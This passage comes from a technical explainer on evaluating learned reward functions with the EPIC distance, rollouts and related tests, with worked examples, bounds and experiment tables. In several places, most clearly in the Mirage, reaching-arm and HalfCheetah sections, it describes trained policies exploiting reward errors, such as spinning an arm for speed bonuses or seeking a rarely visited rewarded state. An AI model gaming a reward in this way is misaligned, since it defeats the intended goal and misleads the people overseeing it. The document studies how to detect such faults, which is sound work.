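Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation. The distance ranges from 0 for rewards that agree perfectly (ρ = 1) to 1 for opposite rewards (ρ = −1). Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71, rather than 0.5. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses EPIC, also gives about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. The distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

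In the A/B/C example, the learned reward was 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Its average is also 1, so the two canonical rewards are

intended: (1, 0, −1)
learned: (1, −1, 0)

With equal weight on all transitions, the average product of the two is (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0)/3 = 1/3. The variance of each is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The correlation is therefore (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. A rollout of the same learned reward shows no regret as long as the agent can reach A.

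Without the canonical form, the harmless change would have looked much worse than the fault. The raw correlation between the intended reward and its shaped version, which gives a reward of 9 for entering C, is −0.48, so the distance between them would have been 0.86.

EPIC also equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards after each is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, the rescaled rewards are (1.22, 0, −1.22) and (1.22, −1.22, 0). Their root-mean-square difference is 1, so the distance is again 0.5. The formula needs its square root to match this definition and satisfy the triangle inequality. Without the root, the intended reward would be 0.25 from (2, 0, 1), which would be 0.25 from (1, 0, 2), but the direct distance from the intended reward to (1, 0, 2) would be 0.75, more than the sum of the other two. With the root, the first two distances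 are 0.5 each and the direct distance is 0.87, which satisfies the inequality.

Other learned rewards for the same three states give a sense of what the number does and doesn't tell a tester.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | EPIC distance | Choice with A open | Choice with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 0 | A, correct | B, correct |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.24 | A, correct | B, correct |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | A, correct | C, wrong |
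| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | B, wrong | B, correct |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | C, wrong | C, wrong |

The rewards (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) are both at an EPIC distance of 0.5 from the intended reward. The agent with (2, 0, 1) behaves perfectly until someone adds a wall, while the agent with (1, 2, 0) goes wrong on its first move. EPIC averages over transitions regardless of which ones an agent will seek out, so the distance does not indicate where a reward is wrong or how soon the error will affect the agent's behaviour.

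The reward (2, 1.9, 0) has the right order but the wrong spacing, as in the Path and Cliff case. An agent using it always picks correctly in a single choice between certain outcomes. But suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Under the intended reward, the gamble is worth 1.4 and B is worth 1, so the agent should gamble. Under the learned reward, the gamble is still worth 1.4 but B is worth 1.9, so the agent chooses B. Rollouts would find this fault too, but only in an environment with random outcomes.

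### The choice of transitions

EPIC needs no test environments, but it does need a coverage distribution, and a poor one can hide a fault as thoroughly as poor test environments can. In the A/B/C example, the distance between the same two rewards can be 0 or 1, depending on which moves are sampled. If the sample contains only moves to A and B, the intended reward takes the values 2 and 1 and the learned one takes 2 and 0. Both rewards are lower for B than for A, and with only two points this makes them perfectly correlated, so the distance is 0. A sample with only A and C also gives 0. With only B and C, the values are 1 and 0 against 0 and 1, and the distance is 1.

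If the robot arm's sample came only from runs with the laptop in one place, it would not show the difference between "avoid the laptop" and "avoid that spot", just as the questions about routes did not.

Making the important transitions rare does less damage than leaving them out. If 98% of the moves in the sample lead to A and 1% each to B and C, the distance between the intended and learned rewards falls only from 0.5 to 0.32. This is because the correlation rescales each reward by its own variation, nearly all of which now comes from the moves to B and C. A finite sample, though, might contain too few of those moves to measure that variation.

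Gleave and colleagues say in their slides that rewards look too similar when coverage is narrow and too different when it is broad. Broad coverage exaggerates the difference because the sample includes disagreements about transitions that will never happen. They recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones where one can.

### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem of the paper connects the distance to behaviour. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

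G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC(R, R̂) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the regret from following the learned reward R̂. ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the intended reward, calculated as its root mean square over the coverage distribution. K expresses the coverage condition. At every time step, and for both best policies, the probability of each transition must be at most K times its probability under D:

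K · D(s, a, s′) ≥ D_π(t, s, a, s′)

If either policy makes a transition that D leaves out, no finite K works, and the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens when the sample contains only moves to A and B but an agent behind the wall heads for C.

The proof is short enough to follow. Rescale both canonical rewards to size 1. The average absolute difference between them under D is then at most 2 · D_EPIC, by the root-mean-square reading above. A policy can concentrate on the transitions where they differ most, but by at most a factor of K, and discounting turns a per-step difference into a total by multiplying it by 1/(1 − γ). So the returns of any one of the two policies under the two rescaled rewards differ by at most

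δ = 2K · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

Now write G for the return under the rescaled intended reward and Ĝ for the return under the rescaled learned one. Then

G(π_R) ≤ Ĝ(π_R) + δ ≤ Ĝ(π_R̂) + δ ≤ G(π_R̂) + 2δ

The middle step holds because π_R̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, so the regret is at most 2δ. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂ because the canonical form has four terms and none is larger than R. Multiplying the factors 2, 2 and 4 gives 16.

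The distance does not depend on the dynamics, so one measurement covers every environment that has the same states, actions and discount and meets the coverage condition. With a uniform D, every environment with those states, actions and discount meets the condition, because K never needs to exceed |S|²|A|, the number of possible transitions.

The price is a very loose bound. Put in the numbers from the A/B/C example, with γ = 0.9 and three actions, one for heading to each state. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 transitions, each with probability 1/27 under a uniform D. When A is open, the best policy goes to A and stays, so from the second step on it makes a single transition with probability 1, and K must be 27. The size of the intended reward is √((4 + 1 + 0)/3) ≈ 1.29, and the distance is 0.5. The bound is

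16 × 27 × 1.29 × 0.5 / 0.1 ≈ 2,790

The highest possible return is 2 at every step forever, or 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the lowest is 0. No policy can lose more than 20, so the theorem's bound on regret adds no information. The true regret is 0 when A is open. If a wall permanently blocks A and the agent settles in C instead of B, it loses 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10.

Even with K = 1, the smallest possible value, the formula would give 103. With K = 27, the distance would have to be below 0.0036, a correlation above 0.99997, to bring the bound down to 20, where it only just starts to be informative. The problem is worse in larger environments. K can reach 405 in the gridworld, which has nine squares and five actions, and 10 million in an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions.

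The theorem guarantees that as a learned reward's distance from the intended one goes to zero, the regret goes to zero too, in all the environments covered. It does not set a threshold below which a reward passes. A tester can use EPIC to rank rewards measured on the same coverage distribution, but has to learn from experience what counts as close. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that some of EPIC's theory fails if the canonical form and the correlation use different distributions, which the original definition permits.

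Continuous states, such as the angles of a robot arm, need an extra assumption. A best policy may follow a line through the space, and a coverage distribution spread over the whole space gives that line zero probability. Changing the reward along that line could then change the regret without changing the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between transitions. Their bound for this case adds a term, proportional to L, for how far the policies' transitions lie from those in the coverage distribution. That term does not fall to zero when the EPIC distance is zero, but a separate proof shows that the regret does, provided the coverage distribution reaches the whole space and the policies don't put positive probability on any single point.

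### Why a large distance guarantees nothing

Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can guarantee a minimum amount of regret in arbitrary environments, so a tester can't reject a learned reward on its distance alone. For example, an environment might move the agent to a random state at every step, whatever the agent does. If the rewards depend only on states, every policy then has the same expected return, and regret is zero even for a learned reward that is the exact opposite of the intended one.

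The argument requires rewards that ignore actions, since an agent could otherwise still avoid a penalty by choosing a different action. But one counterexample is enough to rule out a general lower bound on regret, and the A/B/C agent with A open is a less artificial one, with zero regret at a distance of 0.5. A high distance is a warning that the faulty reward could cause regret in some environment, but an owner whose robot will only work with A open loses nothing by keeping it. Skalse and colleagues later obtained a lower bound on worst-case regret by making their distance depend on the dynamics of one environment.

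### Estimating the distance from samples

In a gridworld, a computer can go through every transition and get the distance exactly. Elsewhere it has to sample.

1. Draw a batch of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a separate batch of N_M states and actions from D_S and D_A.
3. For each transition (s, a, s′) in the first batch, average R over the second batch twice, once for leaving s′ and once for leaving s. Add γ times the average for s′ to R(s, a, s′) and subtract the average for s.
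4. Do the same for the other reward, and take the Pearson distance between the two lists of results.

The constant −γE[R(S, A, S′)] can be dropped because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The number of reward evaluations grows with N_V × N_M, so doubling both batch sizes makes the calculation take four times as long.

Gleave and colleagues timed this on PointMass, a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. They compared five hand-written rewards with one another, 25 comparisons in all, and also computed two simpler distances of their own. *Episode Return Correlation* (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns of the same runs under two rewards. *Nearest Point in Equivalence Class* (NPEC) searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward closest to the other.

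| Method | Time | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096, 3 repeats | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768, 30 repeats | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.0056 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC, 3 repeats | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.32 |
| Training policies, 3 repeats | 4 hours 6 minutes | not given |

The training time is an estimate based on one policy, which took 16 minutes and 23 seconds and a million environment steps. Testing five rewards with three repeats each requires 15 policies. The quick version of EPIC used 8,192 steps per repeat. EPIC requires choosing a coverage distribution and the number of samples, whereas a rollout test also depends on the training algorithm and settings such as its learning rate and batch size. Even the slow version's widest interval, 0.0056, is larger than 0.0036, the value at which the regret bound for three states first became informative.

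EPIC was also the most accurate on PointMass, where it put equivalent pairs of rewards less than 0.001 apart. NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 for one such pair because its gradient descent search stopped short of the nearest equivalent reward. ERC gave 0.56 for an equivalent pair, and more sampling would not have helped. Shaping shifts the return of a run by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state. PointMass starts at random positions, so the shift varies from run to run and distorts the correlation. A suitable potential can make ERC take any value.

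On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some rewards were for running and others for backflips, each either forwards or backwards. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, a similarity that EPIC missed. Gleave and colleagues still advise against using ERC alone, since shaping can make its results misleading.

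The time saved depends on how quickly the reward runs. The slow version of EPIC evaluated a reward about a billion times per repeat (32,768 × 32,768), which is practical for a short formula or a small network. Slower rewards need smaller batches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used 1,024 transitions with 128 samples for the canonical form, about 131,000 combinations, and took the transitions from runs of a policy already good at the task. Sampling this way takes little compute and is realistic, but by the reasoning about coverage, it gives little weight to mistakes that only a bad policy would make.

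## Learned rewards in a maze, and a reward built to hide its fault

So far, every reward that EPIC has measured was a short, handwritten formula. Gleave and colleagues also ran the first experiment to test the same learned rewards both ways. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, then trained new policies on the learned reward to see how well those policies performed.

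The experiment uses PointMaze, a simulated maze from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). The agent is a point that slides across a small room and has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around is on the left in the training maze and on the right in the test maze, and nothing else changes. On their project page, Fu and colleagues explain that they moved the wall because a robot may learn its reward in a laboratory and then work in a home. They compare judging the reward only where the robot learned it to "testing on your training set".

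### Four learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for the maze, each a small neural network.

- *Regression*: the network sees single transitions together with their true rewards and learns to predict the number. In a real task nobody has these numbers, so this is roughly the best that reward learning could hope for.
- *Preferences*: the network learns from comparisons between five-step pieces of behaviour, where the piece with more true reward wins.
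- *State-only AIRL* and *state-action AIRL*: the network learns from demonstrations, by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Fu and colleagues introduced along with the maze.

In AIRL, a classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from those of a policy in training, while the policy tries to pass for the expert. The classifier gives each transition a score

f(s, a, s′) = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

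and estimates the probability that the step came from the expert as eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking that action. After training, g is the learned reward. The h terms have the form of potential shaping, and their job is to absorb any shaping that would otherwise end up in g. In the state-only version g depends only on the state, and in the state-action version it depends on the action too.

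This matters once the wall moves. Suppose the agent stands at X, in front of the training wall, and γ is 0.9. A step left takes it to L, and a step right runs into the wall and leaves it at X. With a potential of 10 at L and 5 at X, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 for going left and 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for going right. A reward that depends on the action can store the 4 as a bonus for going left at X, which a state-only reward cannot do. If the wall then moves to the left side of X, a step left also leaves the agent at X, so genuine shaping would now add −0.5. The stored bonus is still 4, and the agent can collect it forever by pushing against the wall.

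Fu and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, if the true reward depends only on the state, state-only AIRL can recover it up to a constant. In their maze experiment, it was the only method that consistently led the agent to the goal after the wall moved.

Gleave and colleagues generated all their training data without human participants. The labels and comparisons came from the true reward, and the 100,000 steps of demonstrations came from an expert policy trained on that reward. AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, so they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return.

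They then froze each reward and trained nine new policies on it in each maze, starting from different random seeds. Each policy trained for a million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average true return of the nine, where closer to zero is better. The distances come from transitions collected by an agent acting at random in the training maze.

| Reward | EPIC distance × 1000 | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
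|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances correctly separate the rewards that gave good policies from those that gave bad ones. The regression and preference rewards, both within 0.07 of the true reward, gave good policies in both mazes, even though the distances were computed only in the training maze. The AIRL rewards gave bad policies. For comparison, a policy that Fu and colleagues trained only to imitate the expert scored −29.9 in the changed maze. The state-action reward's distance of 0.776 is above the 0.71 of an unrelated reward and corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2.

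Gleave and colleagues drew the training data for the regression and preference rewards from the same kind of runs that they used to measure distance, which probably makes both look better than they are. They learned the AIRL rewards only from demonstrations in a single maze. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why more demonstrations of that kind would not have been enough. They calculate how much the expert's best policy changes when each part of the reward changes slightly. If the policy doesn't change at all, no number of demonstrations can reveal that part. This happens with shaping and with rewards in states that the expert cannot reach, such as the spot where the wall stands during training, which the agent can cross once the wall has moved.

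Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for the next demonstration, much as He and Dragan's robot proposes the next environment for its designer. The learner needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the other tested methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward.

### What the returns leave open

Training on the preference reward gave a better result in the test maze than training on the true reward, at −5.04 against −6.59, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. No policy can beat the best policy for the true reward, so PPO must not have found that policy when it trained on the true reward. A gap of 1.5 between two rewards in this table may therefore reflect only how easy they are to train on.

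The policy trained alongside the state-only AIRL reward scored −5.43 in the training maze, almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. A tester who ran only this policy would have accepted the reward, but nine new policies trained on that reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze.

The low returns could still come from the training. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the wall shift with state-only AIRL, and their rewards did transfer. They learned the reward with PPO and then retrained with either PPO or SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Both worked in this maze, and the SAC policy came close to one trained on the true reward. When they learned the reward with SAC, the results were poor whichever algorithm they used for retraining. Zhang and colleagues blame earlier failures on the choice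 of algorithm, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gleave and colleagues had used PPO for both stages, a combination that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

The EPIC distance helps here because computing it involves no policy training. The state-only reward's distance from the true reward was 0.57, so it really was far off. A tester without a reference reward could instead score the old and new policies by the learned reward. If the new policies score higher than the old one, training has worked and the reward is at fault. If they score lower, training has failed, because the old policy already does better under the learned reward.

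An earlier version of Gleave and colleagues' paper reports different AIRL rewards for the same maze.

| Earlier version | EPIC distance × 1000 | Policy trained alongside | New policies, training maze | New policies, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | 488 | −9.44 | −28.5 | −11.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 548 | −6.69 | −6.91 | −28.5 |

This state-action reward would have passed a test that retrained an agent in the training maze. Its fault showed up in retraining only when the wall was moved. Gleave and colleagues compare such cases to a "memorized" reward, which gives reward only in states the expert visited. A memorized reward produces the expert's route in the training maze but sends the agent straight into the wall in the test maze. The state-action reward's EPIC distance was large even though it was measured entirely in the training maze.

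The experiment also provides little evidence about AIRL itself, because each of the two versions contains one reward per method and the nine seeds repeat only the policy training. The link between distance and return is based on four learned rewards, two close to the true reward and two far from it.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues added a fifth reward, Mirage, which they designed to have a misleadingly low distance from the true reward. It equals the true reward except near one state that agents rarely visit. Policies trained on it average −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze, evidently because they head for that state instead of the goal.

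They measured all five rewards on transitions from three policies in the training maze. One acted at random, one was an expert, and the third was a mixture that had a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They also tried four deliberately odd sources of transitions. The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward, times 1000.

| Source of transitions | Regression | Preferences | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | Mirage |
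|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 35.8 | 68.7 | 572 | 776 | 17.0 |
| Expert | 33.7 | 100 | 520 | 930 | 0.05 |
| Mixture | 26.1 | 56.8 | 404 | 894 | 397 |
| Random runs with states and actions shuffled | 128 | 147 | 573 | 771 | 42.4 |
| Random numbers in place of states | 398 | 433 | 541 | 628 | 0.06 |
| Random actions inside a tiny square | 705 | 463 | 713 | 558 | 0.03 |
| Policy that heads for the wrong corner | 206 | 349 | 710 | 669 | 0.05 |

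The four learned rewards keep the same order across the first three sources, and none of their distances changes by as much as a factor of two. But Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of them on random actions, and on expert runs its distance is zero within the error of the calculation. Its fault shows only on the mixture, where its distance is 0.397, almost the same as the state-only AIRL reward's.

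The mixture probably works because it can reach places that neither policy would reach alone. A random agent seldom gets far from its start, and an expert seldom leaves its route. The mixture switches between the two every 20 steps on average, so it can follow the expert for a while and then wander off the route.

Comparing rewards only on transitions from inside the tiny square gives badly misleading results. The square is 0.09 wide, and the goal is 0.5 away. On these transitions, the regression reward looks unrelated to the true reward and the state-action AIRL reward looks better, although the regression reward trains good policies and the AIRL reward trains terrible ones. The true reward presumably changes so little within the square that small errors in the network dominate the correlation. Data from real tasks can be narrow too, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*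 describes how direct comparison suffers when only a small subset of transitions is available.

A careful tester would have suspected Mirage from the 95% interval for its distance on random actions, which runs from 0.003 to 0.035. The upper end is more than double the estimate, whereas the intervals for the four learned rewards all stay within 1% of their estimates. Mirage's wide interval suggests that its estimate depends on a few rare transitions. There is no such sign in the expert runs, because they seem to miss the faulty region altogether.

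Retraining exposed Mirage in both mazes. In training, a policy tries many actions and repeats those that get high reward, so it searches for places where the reward is too high, which a fixed sample of transitions cannot do. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test gives information only about the transitions it visits. That limit applies to both methods, but they visit different transitions.

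The search can also miss errors. If Mirage had wrongly punished the rare state instead of rewarding it, policies would have avoided that state, and their returns would have looked perfect as long as the best route lay elsewhere. The error would matter only when a moved wall forced the agent through that state. The search can also miss a state where the reward is too high if the policy never reaches it during training.

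Neither method can find a fault in the learned reward for a transition that is impossible in the test environment. But Gleave and colleagues expect distances measured in one environment to carry over to another when the agent can reach much the same states in both, as it can in the two mazes.

### The same distance for noise and for a dangerous bonus

Mirage's fault was in transitions that the sample mostly missed. A fault confined to a few transitions can also look harmless when the sample includes them in the right proportion, as a short calculation shows.

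Take a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a bonus B. On one transition in a thousand, B is five times the standard deviation of the true reward, and on all others it is zero. Assume that the bonus is independent of the true reward, and ignore canonicalisation, which would spread a little of the error to other transitions. If we scale the true reward to a variance of 1, the variance of the bonus is

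0.001 × 0.999 × 5² ≈ 0.025

The covariance between the two rewards is still 1, because the bonus is independent. The learned reward has a variance of 1.025, so

ρ = 1 / √1.025 ≈ 0.988

and the Pearson distance is √((1 − 0.988)/2), or about 0.078 before rounding the correlation.

The preference reward, which trained good policies in both mazes, had a distance of 0.069. A tester who accepted it on that basis would have little reason to reject a reward with a distance of 0.078.

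Independent noise with a variance of 0.025 would give the same 0.078. Such noise adds an error of about 0.16 standard deviations to every transition. If it follows a bell curve, the largest of a thousand such errors is typically about half a standard deviation, so an agent gains little by seeking it out. The bonus is five standard deviations, ten times as large. If the agent can repeat the transition that gives the bonus, it collects that amount at every step and may well abandon the goal.

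For small errors, the distance is roughly

D ≈ ½ · b · √p

where b is the size of the bonus in standard deviations and p is the share of transitions that carry it. A bonus ten times as large on a hundredth as many transitions leaves the distance unchanged. So 50 standard deviations on one transition in 100,000 also gives about 0.078, but a sample will often miss it. A batch of 32,768 transitions, the size that Gleave and colleagues used, has a 72% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is zero. With exactly one, the estimate jumps to about 0.13. Repeated batches would then disagree widely, as they did for Mirage.

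EPIC's regret bound allows for concentrated faults through the factor K. If a policy settles on a transition with a coverage of one in a thousand, K must be at least 1,000, which makes the bound at least a thousand times looser than at K = 1. A tester who has both rewards can more simply list the transitions on which the rescaled canonical rewards differ most. In this example, the bonus would be at the top of the list.

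### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues also tried ERC and NPEC, the simpler distances from their PointMass comparison, on the maze rewards. Both fail in instructive ways.

*Episode return correlation* (ERC) measures the distance between two rewards by correlating the returns they give to whole runs, so shaping can distort it when the runs start in different states. Suppose half the runs start at X and half at Y, and we shape both rewards with a potential of c at X and 0 elsewhere. Each run from X loses c under both rewards. As c grows, nearly all the variation in returns comes from the starting state, and the distance goes to 0 however different the original rewards were. If the potential at X is c for one reward and −c for the other, the distance goes to 1.

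In PointMaze, ERC put the four learned rewards in the same order as EPIC on all three main sources. Its distances were less stable, with the preference reward's ranging from 0.020 on the mixture to 0.36 on expert runs. On random actions, ERC handled Mirage slightly better than EPIC did. It put Mirage at 0.035 from the true reward, farther than regression (0.010) or preferences (0.025). Adding up rewards over whole runs may help, since a run that stays in the faulty region counts the error many times. But Mirage's distance was still far below that of either AIRL reward.

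*Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) starts from the smallest difference between R₂ and any rescaled and shaped version of R₁:

D_U(R₁, R₂) = min over R equivalent to R₁ of ‖R − R₂‖

Here ‖R − R₂‖ is the size of the difference over the coverage distribution. Doubling R₂ doubles this number, so it still depends on scale. Minimising over versions of both rewards would not help, because one can shrink both towards zero and the answer would always be 0. NPEC instead divides by the distance from a reward of zero everywhere:

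D_NPEC(R₁, R₂) = D_U(R₁, R₂) / D_U(0, R₂)

A value of 1 means that R₁ gets no closer to R₂ than a reward of zero does.

The NPEC distance between two rewards can depend on which comes first. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states that the agent can never leave and no discounting, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. Halving (0, 2) gives (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1) by an average of 0.5, but every multiple of (1, 1) differs from (0, 2) by an average of at least 1. Both original rewards differ from zero by an average of 1, so normalizing leaves the distances at 0.5 and 1. NPEC is therefore not a pseudometric, and a tester cannot use the triangle inequality to replace a true reward that takes a lot of resources to evaluate with a stand-in.

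The gradient descent search can stop early in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio can be too low or too high. In PointMaze, the computed NPEC distance for the preference reward was 0.0085 on random actions and 1.33 on expert runs, although by definition the distance cannot exceed 1.

The running time of 8 hours and 16 minutes for NPEC on PointMass comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 31 hours. NPEC was much slower than EPIC by either figure.

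Gleave and colleagues did not time the policy training in PointMaze separately. They trained 108 policies, one for each combination of six rewards, two mazes and nine seeds. If each took 16 minutes and 23 seconds, as one policy did on PointMass, training them one after another would take about 29 hours. A tester could use fewer seeds, and Mirage's failure was clear enough that a few would probably have shown it.

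EPIC's running time doesn't include the time needed to collect transitions. Collecting them with random actions takes almost no time, but on those transitions EPIC rated Mirage the best of the five rewards. EPIC detected Mirage's fault on a mixture that included transitions from an expert policy, which Gleave and colleagues had to train on the true reward.

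## Rewards that fail when a new policy is trained on them

In the maze, new policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward did poorly, although the policy learned alongside that reward did well. McKinney and colleagues looked for the same failure in rewards learned from comparisons.

In this kind of learning, training alternates between the reward and the sampler. The sampler produces some runs, a labeller compares them, the reward network fits the answers, and the sampler trains on the updated reward before producing more runs. The sampler therefore learns the basics of the task from earlier versions of the reward, and the final version only has to keep its behaviour from getting worse. A new policy starts with random behaviour, so it needs the final reward to distinguish bad behaviour from slightly less bad behaviour.

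### Better behaviour, worse reward

Their main experiment, from 2023, used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program that knew the true reward labelled 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons constant and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

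With longer training, the sampler performed better, but new policies trained on the learned rewards performed worse. Ranking the rewards by their samplers' performance would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons explain this. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled behaviour was already good, so the network had little data on how to get from bad running to good. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good. This is still a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a ten-by-ten gridworld. There, the rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but new policies trained on those rewards did about as well as before.

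In another gridworld, a wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 board in half, and the agent should stay in the inside half. Over 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had rarely gone outside, so the data barely constrained the rewards there, and some networks gave outside cells more reward than any inside cell. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have shown the difference.

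Averaging helps because it reduces the largest errors. Suppose the errors on 200 outside cells are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest is typically about 2.7. Averaging five independent networks divides this by √5, which gives 1.2. But if the data cause the same error in all five networks, averaging doesn't remove it.

### Accurate on new comparisons, wrong in use

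In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied errors of that kind. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on the person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 runs of varying quality and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from other runs, then trained new policies on it for a million steps each, with three seeds.

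| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward, and spinning let the arm reach speeds far above any in the data.

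In the feeding task, nearly all runs approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's position along that line, with the mouth at 0 and the front on the negative side. In front of the mouth, −|y| and y are equal, so we cannot tell from the data which one the reward should follow. Two units behind the mouth, −|y| is −2 and y is +2. The learned reward roughly followed y, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The new pairs came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs, so testing on them could not reveal this error.

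Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between rewards. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Results were worse when the reward network had irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, or lacked relevant ones. In the feeding task, new policies succeeded 97% of the time when the network had information about the food and 4% of the time when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

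Tien and colleagues also measured EPIC distances between the learned and true rewards, both on the kind of data used to learn the reward and on transitions from policy training. The two rows in each pair can be compared only with each other.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
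| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| With food information | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Without food information | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-learning data, the larger network looks slightly better than the smaller one. On the policy-training data it looks worse, and its distance is about the same as that of an unrelated reward. The labels with errors produce the same reversal, though the differences are small. The reward-learning data mixed expert and random actions, much like the data that exposed Mirage, so such a mixture does not always reveal a faulty reward. The policy-training data reveal the fault, but a tester can get them only by doing the training that EPIC was supposed to avoid. The reward without food information, however, already had a distance of 0.684 on the reward-learning data, so a tester could have rejected it before training a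 policy.

### Bad reward or failed training

To tell a bad reward from failed training, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, the new one and one trained on the true reward. If the learned reward were right, the policy trained on the true reward should score about as high as any other. In the reaching task it scored 3.4, while the new policy, which spun the arm, scored 45.0. Training had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong. The feeding and scratching tasks gave the same result.

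HalfCheetah gave a different one.

| Comparisons used to learn the reward | Policy trained on | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | Learned reward | 1,608 | 1,627 |
| 780 | True reward | 1,101 | 3,447 |
| 52,326 | Learned reward | 191 | 1,237 |
| 52,326 | True reward | 816 | 3,447 |

With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was at fault. With 52,326, the new policy was bad by either standard, and training had missed a policy that scored four times as high under the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to failed training, which explains the bad policy but doesn't show that the reward is sound. A better algorithm might find a policy that neither training run found, one that scores above 816 but runs badly.

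Training on the true reward is also a control. In the feeding task, a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even without information about the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning, not policy training. The control shows that the algorithm can solve the task, but a correct learned reward can still be harder to train on, for instance because of shaping.

An exploit may appear in only some training runs, so the number of seeds matters. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test with a frozen reward in which the policy from one seed exploited the reward's errors. Its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed, but the average over seeds barely changed, so a tester has to look at the worst result as well as the average. If an exploit appears in one training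 run in five, the chance that none of three runs finds it is 0.8³, or 51%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 14 seeds.

Training policies with more seeds also can't make up for learning the reward only once. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five policies on each, which can show whether a failure comes from one unlucky reward or from the method. Using a second training algorithm similarly helps show whether a policy failed because of the reward or because of how one algorithm explores.

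### Why a small error can cause a large loss

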